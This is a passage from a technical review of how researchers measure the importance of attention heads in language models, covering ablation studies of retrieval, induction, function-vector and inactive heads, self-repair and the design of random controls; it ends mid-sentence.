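Some of Park and colleagues' emergent heads seem to have been essential before the training that supposedly produced them. In another set of tests, they removed or rescaled heads that had emerged during their own training runs. The starting scores match those of the 1.5B base model, so that appears to be the model they altered:

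| Change to the heads | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Remove heads from supervised fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Multiply their outputs by 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| Multiply outputs of heads from reinforcement learning by 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| Halve their outputs | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |

If so, the base model needed heads outside its own circuit to do mathematics. These heads may support something basic, such as producing coherent text, rather than reasoning itself. Either way, a head's absence from the circuit doesn't show that the head had no function.

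The rescaling results are also evidence against the simplest alternative, that the model improves by strengthening a few existing heads. Strengthening the heads from reinforcement learning and halving their output both raised the MATH score and lowered the AIME score. Halving raised the MATH score more, and it also raised the AMC score, which strengthening lowered. However, multiplying a head's output by a constant only crudely imitates training, which can also change where a head attends and how later layers use its output.

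Other research more generally supports the idea that post-training strengthens what a model already has. Prakash and colleagues, cited by Park and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on a task that involves tracking objects mainly enhanced existing mechanisms. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) uses edge scores to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and reports stronger and more varied activity afterwards. Its edges include feed-forward blocks as well as heads, so the result doesn't show that particular heads are responsible.

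A more direct test would be to put the base model's weights back into the emergent heads of a reasoning model. If the model's reasoning got much worse, and restoring the same number of other heads in the same layers had little effect, training must have changed something important in the emergent heads. Repeating the post-training several times would show whether the same heads change each time.

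## Are the heads with recognisable patterns the important ones?

Heads with recognisable patterns are sometimes among the most important, but the pattern alone doesn't reliably show which heads matter. Removing the heads that copy facts from a long document can destroy a model's ability to find those facts. But removing hundreds of heads that attend to exactly the right symbol can do less damage than removing the same number at random. Researchers have had more success choosing heads by their effect on the answer.

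### Specialised heads in translation

Early evidence for specialised heads came from machine translation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) identified three kinds in the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. Positional heads attend to a neighbouring word, syntactic heads link words such as a verb and its subject, and rare-word heads attend to the least common words in the sentence. When the researchers used trainable gates to remove heads, these specialised heads were the last to be removed. On an English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the translation score by only 0.15 BLEU points.

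This supports the idea that a few specialised heads account for most of the heads' contribution to performance, but the result partly depends on the gates. When Michel and colleagues kept a similar share of these heads without retraining, their translation model lost about 6 BLEU points. Training the gates may let the rest of the network adjust. The heads that survive are probably useful, but some of the removed heads may be useful too, because gates can remove a head that has a backup, as in the three-head example.

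### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the model's answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if it gives that token in the needle more attention than any other and the model writes the same token next. The head's score is the share of the needle that it copies:

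$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model. In the four model families they studied, only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45–73% scored zero.

Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. With a few retrieval heads masked, the models typically gave part of the needle, and with more masked they made up an answer. Masking retrieval heads also lowered a Mistral model's score on questions about news articles by up to 23.1%.

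How much these heads matter depends on the task. Masking them hurt the Mistral model's performance significantly when it reasoned step by step, but made little difference when it answered immediately from what it already knew.

Later studies confirm the main result. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, masked 87 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B, and accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to 0%. Masking 87 random heads had no effect. Bayram found the same contrast in a Qwen model.

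Heads chosen at random from the whole model are a fairly weak control, because they may come from different layers than the heads being tested. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses a better control, which matches the number of random heads to the number of retrieval heads in each layer. The task was to find a record at a given position in a sequence. Removing 128 retrieval heads left a Qwen model with 10.9% accuracy, while removing the control heads left it with 98.1%. In a Gemma model, removing only eight retrieval heads left 44.7% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the control, although removing fewer than six had mixed effects.

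It is less certain which individual heads deserve the label. Bayram compared two detection methods, one based on attention just before the answer and the other on attention while the model writes it. Of all the heads that either method picked in Qwen2.5 7B, only 22% were on both lists. The lists were equally long, so about 36% of each list also appeared on the other.

The length of the text also changes which heads score highest. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) describes masking the top 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. Heads chosen using texts of about 8,000 tokens still mattered in texts of more than 100,000. Masking them reduced accuracy to 9.1% for finding text and 0% for finding images. There is therefore better evidence that retrieval heads matter as a group than there is for any exact list of them.

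Fine-tuning seems to leave retrieval heads largely in place. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the scores of heads in base models and in versions trained further. Correlations between model families were below 0.1, which they attribute to differences in pretraining. But the numbering of heads is arbitrary, so training the same model twice could also produce a low correlation between the two runs.

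### Using retrieval heads to improve a model

If retrieval heads matter for long texts, masking them should produce bad answers that a model can be trained to avoid. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had each model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked. They then trained the model to prefer the answers it gave when intact. As controls, they masked other heads instead. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

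| Heads masked to produce the worse answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| The same number of other heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| The same number chosen from all heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |

Masking retrieval heads gave the largest gain for Llama, but masking other heads gave about a third as much. For Qwen3, masking heads at random did slightly better than masking retrieval heads at this length, though it did worse than no training at shorter lengths. Ma and Okazaki found larger gains in models whose retrieval scores were concentrated in fewer heads, which could explain the difference between Llama and Qwen3.

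This experiment provides some of the more useful evidence about retrieval heads because it makes a model stronger instead of only damaging it. However, the training could change any of the model's weights, so the better scores don't show that the retrieval heads themselves improved.

### Solving the same task with different patterns

A model may not need a sensible-looking attention pattern to do a task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained small transformers on sequences of matching brackets, where "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to know the last unclosed opening bracket. The obvious solution is a head that attends to that bracket.

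However, a head can also solve the task by attending equally to every bracket. After "[()", the next closing bracket must be "]". Suppose the value vectors are (1, 0) for "[", (0, 1) for "(" and (0, −1) for ")". A head that attends only to "[" outputs (1, 0). A head that gives each bracket a third of its attention outputs (0.33, 0), because the vectors for "(" and ")" cancel. Rescaling makes the two outputs identical.

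Wen and colleagues prove that this cancellation is possible for many different attention patterns. They call the requirement the balance condition:

$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_q - e_{q'}) = 0$$

The vectors $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first layer's outputs for a matching pair of brackets, while $e_q$ and $e_{q'}$ are its outputs for any two closing brackets the head might attend from. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the matrices that produce keys and queries. The condition means that the difference between the pair's attention scores is the same for every closing bracket the head attends from. The ratio of the two brackets' attention weights is then constant, so one set of value vectors can make every matching pair cancel. Equal attention satisfies the condition because all the scores are the same.

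The proof applies to models with two layers, trained with a squared-error loss, whose predictions are optimal for sequences of any length. It also assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. This assumption doesn't weaken the conclusion, since a less restricted first layer would only allow more solutions.

The balance condition is necessary only if every bracket contributes to the head's output after rescaling. Wen and colleagues show that it is also sufficient by using a large six-layer feed-forward network, which can perform much of the computation that a more selective attention pattern would otherwise perform.

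Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Models with at least 97% accuracy had very different attention patterns, and most did not attend mainly to the last unclosed bracket. However, models closer to the balance condition generalised better, and encouraging balance during training improved performance on longer sequences. Attention therefore differed between weaker and stronger models, but looking for bracket-matching heads would not reveal the difference.

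The result with brackets shows that finding a sensible attention pattern in one model but not in another is weak evidence that the second model can't do the task. It doesn't show how often attention patterns are misleading in large language models, because brackets are much simpler than natural language.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads are easy to recognise, but they may not be the most important heads for learning a task from worked examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt scored each head on its attention on repeated random tokens and on its effect on answers. They classed the top 2% on the first measure as induction heads and the top 2% on the second as function-vector heads.

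The induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. Seven models had no heads in both groups, and the others had an overlap of 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

This overlap in behaviour could make induction heads look more important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt therefore mean-ablated up to 20% of heads, choosing those with the highest induction scores but keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy greatly, and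 the gap between the effects of the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for improving answers after worked examples and then tested them on the same kind of task, whereas they chose the other heads for their attention to random tokens. They did use separate tasks to select and test the heads, so they weren't simply measuring the same result twice.

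The ranking changed when Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better the models predict the 500th token in a text than the 50th, the score that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. Much of the apparent disagreement with earlier research therefore comes from using the name "in-context learning" for two different measures.

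In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

Induction may be a stepping stone towards the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, function-vector heads may do several things at once, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples started to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads may therefore matter most in the finished model without being responsible for its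 early progress.

### Heads that resemble human brain activity

Pinier and colleagues tested whether heads that resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs. They used 17 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. The task was again to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, and the brain recordings came from people doing a version of it with icons. The researchers gave every head three scores:

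- The brain score compares differences between patterns in the head's output with differences in electrical activity at the front of the scalp. With eight patterns, there are 28 pairs to compare.
- The concept score measures whether the head gives similar outputs for the same abstract pattern in English words, German words and symbols, and in different question formats.
- The function-vector score is the attribution-patching estimate of how much the head helps to restore the correct answer.

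Brain scores had almost no relation to function-vector scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. Their average correlation with concept scores was slightly higher, at 0.10, but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models.

The researchers then zero-ablated heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the average drop for five random orders. They also ranked heads by similarity to two attention patterns common among the most brain-aligned heads in Llama 3.1 70B. "Novelty" heads attend to a symbol that appears only once, and "repetition" heads attend to symbols that recur.

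| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-aligned | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty | No more than 0.3 points | Any share tested |

Brain-aligned heads matter somewhat, since removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did in 15 of the 17 models. But function-vector heads matter much more on this task, and their lead may be even larger than the table shows. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the loss beyond random removal can't exceed the accuracy that remains after removing random heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 function-vector heads, about 16% of the total, reduced accuracy to zero.

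As in Yin and Steinhardt's comparison, the function-vector ranking had an advantage because it used the correct answers to a version of the same task. The other rankings used no information about which heads help the model answer.

### Heads that look where people look

The novelty heads are the most surprising case. Pinier and colleagues compared these heads' attention with how long people looked at each symbol. After they adjusted for general preferences for certain positions, the correlation averaged 0.37 and was positive in all 17 models. Without that adjustment, the average was slightly negative.

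In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the correct answer. Agreement with human gaze was higher for those patterns (0.47) than for the other three (0.12). Novelty heads therefore often attend to the correct answer. Yet removing 30% of heads in order of novelty left accuracy 14 points higher than removing 30% at random. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while random removal gave a median below 50%.

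Pinier and colleagues suggest that this pattern could be a by-product of the softmax, which forces every head to put its attention somewhere. The heads that show it are also not a small specialised group. On average, 46.7% of a model's heads resembled the novelty template closely enough to meet the researchers' cutoff.

But the location of the heads could explain much of the result. The random heads did not come from the same layers as the novelty heads. In another test, on Llama 3.1 70B, removing 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from similar layers lowered it by 15 points, which reverses the order in the table.

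The same test makes repetition heads look less important. Removing 25 heads with neither pattern, spread across the same layers in the same proportions, lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. It reduced the log-probability of the correct answer slightly more than removing all 130 repetition heads did. An ordinary head in those layers may therefore matter more than a repetition head. This test covered only one model, but it shows that comparisons with random heads can be misleading unless the layers match.

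A test of Pythia 1.4B supports the original finding that novelty heads matter little. During training, their attention grew closer to the final pattern, but their measured contribution to predicting repeated sequences stayed small. In the finished model, removing the 32 heads most similar to the template lowered accuracy on the pattern task from 42.5% to 39.5%.

The smaller base version of Qwen2.5 did better than the larger one, with the 32B model getting 74.5% of the patterns right and the 72B model only 54.0%. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the 72B model was ahead, with 87.5% against 77.5%. Comparing the heads of the two base models could help separate the effects of size and performance. However, the question format had a large effect on some models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.5% on multiple-choice questions but 91.5% when it answered without options, so the 72B model's low score may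 not reflect a general weakness at recognising patterns.

### Inactive heads

Attention patterns are also an unreliable guide to which heads are doing nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 scores for finding heads that a model can do without on a particular input. Six of them measure the attention given to the first token, the entropy of the attention, the length of the first value vector, the average length of all the value vectors, the length of the head's output at the last token, and that length averaged over all tokens. The other six divide each of these by its average for the layer.

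For each input, the researchers zero-ablated the heads that passed a cutoff, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The table gives the largest share of heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
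| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.67% | 8.78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The average length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best score for eight of the 14 models. This makes sense because a head's output depends on value vectors as well as attention weights. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were strong sinks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could safely switch off only 8.56% when they selected heads by attention to the first token, but the two studies used different prompts and cutoffs.

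The averages exaggerate the advantage somewhat, because the last column uses whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model, while the middle column uses only one. Attention to the first token was the best score for three models, including Qwen2.5 14B. It did worst on the OLMo models, which may have few strong sinks. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct on MMLU required lowering the cutoff to 7.7% of a head's attention.

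The researchers chose different heads for each input, so the 12.18% is not a fixed set of useless heads. They cite earlier research on a head in Llama 2 7B that was inactive on Wikipedia text but active on GitHub text. Each MMLU question also requires only a single answer, so a head that does nothing there could still matter when the model writes a long reply.

The share of inactive heads had no clear link to model strength. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share was highest in the smallest model (14.42%) and lowest in the 7-billion-parameter model (7.54%), with 11.04% in the largest. Instruction tuning raised the share in OLMo 2 7B from 8.34% to 19.54% but lowered it in Llama 3.1 8B from 17.11% to 10.97%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the distribution of head scores little, so heads that look similar may still differ in how much removing them harms the model.

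### Essential to the model but not to the task

The results on retrieval heads and brackets are compatible, because a trained model can depend on a head that it could have learned to work without.

In the bracket example, suppose the model has learned to attend only to the last unclosed bracket. It never uses the value vector for ")", so that vector could be anything, including (0, 1), the same as for "(". If a researcher replaces the head's pattern with equal attention after "[()", the output becomes (0.33, 0.67). This is closer to "(" than "[", so the model may predict the wrong closing bracket. The original pattern therefore looks essential, but if further training changes the vector for ")" to (0, −1), equal attention gives (0.33, 0) and the model can get the right answer again.

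Similarly, Wu and colleagues and Bayram showed that trained models depend on their retrieval heads, but they didn't show that every model needs such heads to find facts in a long text. If a strong model has prominent retrieval heads and a weak one doesn't, masking the strong model's heads can't show whether the weak model performs worse because it lacks them.

Induction heads might be necessary for function-vector heads to develop, even if the finished model hardly needs them for tasks with worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

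## When does a head-importance score mislead?

A correctly calculated importance score can still mislead. A head may score low just because other parts of the model compensate for it, or high just because the model is easily damaged. Models differ in both ways, so two models can have different scores even when their heads matter equally. Scores also depend on which part of the model's output they cover, which is a problem for models that reason before they answer.

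### Self-repair

Early evidence that models compensate for missing heads came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how the smallest GPT-2 identifies which of two people receives something. They found backup heads that copy the right name when the heads that normally do so are missing. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that several families of models also compensate for missing single heads, although the compensation was incomplete and varied between prompts.

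Self-repair happens within one forward pass, so only later layers can do it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, so none of them can respond to the loss of another.

Some self-repair happens without a backup head, because models rescale the final vector before turning it into a prediction, and this partly makes up for whatever was removed. Suppose the final vector is (6, 8), which has length 10, and its first entry is the score for the correct answer. If one head contributes (3, 0), removing it leaves (3, 8), which has length 8.54. Rescaling that to length 10 gives (3.51, 9.36), so the score for the correct answer falls by 2.49 instead of 3.

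If $c$ is what a head contributes in the intact model and $r$ is the share that the rest of the model makes up, ablation measures

$$\Delta = (1-r)\,c$$

If $r$ were the same in two models, it would lower both scores but keep them in the right order, whereas a different $r$ in each model can reverse the order. For example, a head that contributes 1.0 in a weak model scores 0.8 if the model repairs 20% of the loss, while a similar head that contributes 1.5 in a strong model scores 0.6 if that model repairs 60%. This may partly explain why the larger GPT-2 models lost so little copying ability without their top five induction heads.

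The score of 0.6 correctly describes what the strong model loses without the head, but it doesn't measure what the head does in the intact model. To separate the two, researchers can also measure how much the head's output directly adds to the correct answer's score with nothing removed. This takes only one run, but it leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

### Removing heads together

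Removing several heads at once can reveal an effect that removing each one separately hides. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories mixed with a memory test. A passage gave a secret code word, and the model had to repeat it later. Four of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out, because their outputs became much more varied across passages as the model learned the task. Xu then zero-ablated them separately and together:

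| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| Head 6 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | −0.4 |

The drops from removing each of the four heads separately add up to 36.6 points, only about half of the drop from removing all four together. Later layers may have compensated when a single head was missing. It may also be that each head raises the score of the right word, which could stay ahead of the alternatives after losing one head's contribution but not after losing all four.

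Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found a similar problem when they asked models to name the main object in a photograph. They stopped a head from passing image information to the text by replacing the keys and values of the image with averages. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score in 80% of cases. They therefore blocked many different sets of heads and fitted a linear equation to the results:

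$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and $\theta_h$ is the head's estimated contribution. The answer's score, $\pi$, is scaled to be 0 when every head is blocked and 1 when none is. On average, the equation explained more than 77% of the variation in each of ten models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters.

Kim and colleagues used the ranking to count how many of the top heads they had to keep, with all others blocked, to bring the score above 0.8. They also counted how many they had to block, with all others intact, to bring it below 0.2. The second number was much larger, which suggests that lower-ranked heads can do much of what the top heads do. The gap grew with model size, so testing heads one at a time may understate the heads' importance more in larger models. However, part of this trend could be due to larger models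 having more heads, and the main test covered only one simple task.

The equation's good fit doesn't rule out backup heads either. In the three-head model, where heads A and B are perfect substitutes, the same method would explain 75% of the variation while giving all three heads equal contributions.

Testing heads in groups takes a lot of compute. Llama 3.1 70B has about 13 million pairs of heads, and a head may have more than one backup. Researchers therefore have to guess which heads work together or test random sets, as Kim and colleagues did.

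Small effects are also hard to add up. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed groups of 100 neurons from the feed-forward networks of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing a group raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases, but the separate effects of the neurons in each group added up to a fall in all 50. Mishra concludes that the neurons' effects cancel. But the typical effect of one neuron was 0.000024, below the estimated rounding error of 0.0001, so the sums may mostly reflect measurement error. Attention heads are much larger than neurons, and many have effects well above that rounding error.

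### Which tokens the score covers

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to measure the loss on. Mishra tested this choice in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two were distilled reasoning models of the same sizes. Mishra mean-ablated each head and measured how much the loss rose on either the reasoning or the final answer.

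Scoring heads by their effect on the final answer can mislead because the answer is usually already in the reasoning. If a model has written "12 − 5 = 7, so she has 7 apples left", it only needs to copy the 7. The average loss on the final answer was at most 0.0036 in all four models, equivalent to a probability of at least 99.6% for the correct tokens. When Mishra removed the reasoning from the prompt, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 19–29%.

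Mishra then pruned the lowest-scoring heads from each model, choosing the number at which pruning by the reasoning scores roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K. The table shows how much higher accuracy was after pruning by the reasoning scores than by the answer scores.

| Model | Heads removed | Advantage in points | 95% interval | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B distilled | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
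| 1.5B instruct | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| 7B distilled | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| 7B instruct | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

Each repeat used a new sample of 128 correct solutions to score the heads. In the 1.5B models, scoring the reasoning was better than scoring the answer every time. The gaps are almost as large as they could be, since half of the original accuracy was only about 31% and 37%, so the models pruned by answer scores got very little right.

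The 7B results are inconclusive. In the distilled model, the three repeats gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points, which vary too widely for their average of −1.1 to be good evidence that the choice of tokens makes no difference. Mishra's paper is also a single-author preprint that tests only small models on school-level mathematics.

Mishra partly blames the damage on the lack of signal in the answer scores, but one of the paper's controls suggests another cause. With the reasoning removed, the model can no longer copy the answer, so scoring the answer gives plenty of signal. Pruning by those scores was still 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than pruning by the reasoning scores in the 1.5B models. A simpler explanation is that the test requires a model to write out its reasoning, and only the reasoning scores measure how well it does that.

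The choice of which tokens to score matters especially when comparing a base model that answers immediately with a reasoning model that works through the steps first. Scoring the final answer would measure calculation in the base model but mostly copying in the reasoning model. Scoring the reasoning takes little extra computation because the model has to process it anyway. Researchers should still score both models on the same text.

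Mishra also recommends judging pruned models by accuracy instead of perplexity. In the distilled 1.5B model, loss on the reasoning was 3.18 higher after pruning by answer scores than after pruning by reasoning scores, so perplexity was about 24 times as high. The abstract's claim that perplexity barely moved when accuracy collapsed therefore isn't true of this model. The 7B instruct model fits the recommendation better. Its loss was 0.35 lower after pruning by answer scores than after pruning by reasoning scores, but its accuracy was also 20.5 points lower, although the accuracy gap is uncertain.

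Mishra tried to isolate reasoning more precisely by subtracting each head's importance on matched text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning, but this didn't help. The new ranking differed from the ordinary one about as much as new rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other. This gives no sign of a separate set of reasoning heads, and the evidence that post-training creates such heads is also weak.

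### One head with nearly all the importance

When Mishra scored the final answer, one head had almost all the importance in the distilled models, with 96.9% of the total in the 1.5B model and 99.6% in the 7B model. In the instruct models, the top head's share was only 26.0% and 59.8%. In each distilled model, the same head came first in all five samples of solutions, and also when Mishra scored the reasoning.

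Removing that head alone reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the distilled 1.5B model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7B model. The answer scores were therefore useful for finding a head that the models seem unable to do without, but they are much less useful for ranking the others. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test, partly because it doesn't separate a failure to reason from a failure to write readable text.

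Before the pruning experiment, Mishra registered a prediction that pruning by importance score would harm models more when their scores were more concentrated. If one head has nearly all the importance, pruning protects that head and removes the others in an almost arbitrary order. Instead, pruning tended to do less harm in models with more concentrated scores, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But with only four models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

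Mishra calls the question unresolved and says the two models with high concentration are the 7B ones. But the paper's own figures show that they are the two distilled models, one of which has 1.5 billion parameters. Any effect of concentration is therefore hard to separate from an effect of distillation, rather than from an effect of size.

### Random heads can matter too

Mishra also removed randomly chosen heads from early layers, one at a time, to see whether the dominant head was unusual. In the distilled 7B model, removing two of the three random heads had little effect on accuracy, but removing the third lowered it by 45.4 points. The average drop was 14.9 points, which is far from the result for any of the three heads. In the distilled 1.5B model, removing any one of the three random heads changed accuracy by no more than 5 points.

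A few essential heads can make random controls very unreliable. Suppose that 2 of a model's 784 heads are essential and a researcher removes 50 at random. About 12% of such sets will contain at least one of the two, so a test of a single set will usually make losing 50 heads look harmless but will occasionally make it look ruinous. Reporting the median and range of many random sets is more informative. Mishra suggests testing 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers.

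The random heads should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones. Xu did this in a 144-head model trained on web text, using sequences where a pair of random tokens appears and then the first token appears again. The full model correctly predicted that the second token would follow 16.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 0.85% without six heads chosen by the variety of their outputs, and to 10.6% without six random heads from the same layers. Removing the random heads lowered accuracy about a third as much as removing the chosen ones.

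Xu says the chosen heads have about four times the effect of the control, but the ratio calculated from the figures is 2.8. Xu also recommends at least five random sets when the control has a large effect, but seems to have used only one here.

Another of Xu's results is hard to interpret because a control is missing. Xu retrained the 51-million-parameter model from a different random start and found four heads in the last two layers that seemed to matter. Removing them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the four first-layer heads that had mattered in the original model lowered it to 25.1%, and Xu concludes that both models use those first-layer heads. But for comparison, Xu removed random heads only from the second model's last two layers. Removing any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy about as much. The numbering of heads is also arbitrary, so there was no particular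 reason to expect the same four to matter in both models.

Some models are sensitive to the removal of almost any heads. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on logic problems with true-or-false answers. They sorted heads into three roles by attention pattern: marking boundaries between clauses, moving information within a clause, and looking up whether a statement is true. They then mean-ablated between 8 and 64 heads at a time.

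In two Qwen3 models, removing heads with these roles lowered accuracy much more than removing other heads. In Mistral 7B, removing either group lowered accuracy sharply. If Chen and colleagues had not removed other heads as a control, Mistral's drop would have looked like good evidence for the roles. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing only eight heads lowered accuracy to about the same level for every role.

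The control heads weren't chosen completely at random, because Chen and colleagues first selected the heads whose removal did the most damage, sorted those into roles, and drew the controls from the rest. The gap in Qwen3 may therefore only show that heads that matter individually also matter in groups. To test the roles, they would need control heads that do similar damage individually but have different attention patterns. Mistral's result is more striking given this selection, because its control heads had also done less damage individually.

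The Qwen3 models were also better at the task, answering about 87% of the problems correctly when the facts came first, compared with about 65% for Llama and Mistral. Chen and colleagues suggest that the roles are clearer in models that find the task easier. But the comparison covers only three model families, so other differences between them could also explain the clearer roles.

When comparing models, it helps to subtract the score drop from removing random heads from the drop from removing the chosen heads. Suppose a strong model loses 30 points without its chosen heads and 2 without random heads, while a weak model loses 40 and 35. The weak model loses more in total, but the choice of heads accounts for only 5 points of its loss, compared with 28 in the strong model.

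Subtracting the effect of removing random heads fails when that removal already brings a model close to guessing, because the model's performance can't fall much further. Removing fewer heads would leave more room to see a difference, but backup heads could then hide it more easily. Testing several numbers of heads helps with both problems, though each number needs its own set of random controls.

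### Do different methods pick the same heads?

Different methods seem to agree fairly well about which heads matter on well-studied tasks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Matryoshka Attribution*, using a benchmark of 12 model and task combinations that included arithmetic and identifying who receives something. Their method's results clearly differed from those of the weaker gradient methods for feed-forward blocks, but not for attention heads. Patching one component at a time gave a ranking similar to theirs. In Llama 3.1 8B, their method also gave high ranks to two heads that earlier research had linked to arithmetic.

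This agreement is an average over short, mostly artificial tasks, so the methods may not agree elsewhere. On factual recall, for example, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching missed most of the top heads.

A method can also work well on one task and fail on another. Arora and colleagues ranked the heads and feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.1 8B on eight further tasks. They kept the top-ranked components, replaced the others with their values from a different prompt, and checked how often the model still preferred the original answer. They repeated this while varying how many components they kept. The table shows the average results, with more weight on the runs that kept few components. The best possible score is 1.

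| Ranking | Four grammar tasks | Four arithmetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.42–0.50 | 0.02 |
| Gradients averaged between the two prompts | 0.48–0.54 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Arora and colleagues' method | 0.49–0.54 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Random order | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.03 |

Attribution patching was nearly as good as the other methods on grammar but no better than chance on arithmetic. Feed-forward blocks may be responsible for the poor arithmetic result, since the weaker methods disagreed mainly about those blocks on the benchmark. Even so, the result is a good reason to check a fast estimate on every new task.

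Arora and colleagues' method learns one ordering of the components that should work well however many of them are kept. Each training step picks a random number, $k$, and gives every component a strength

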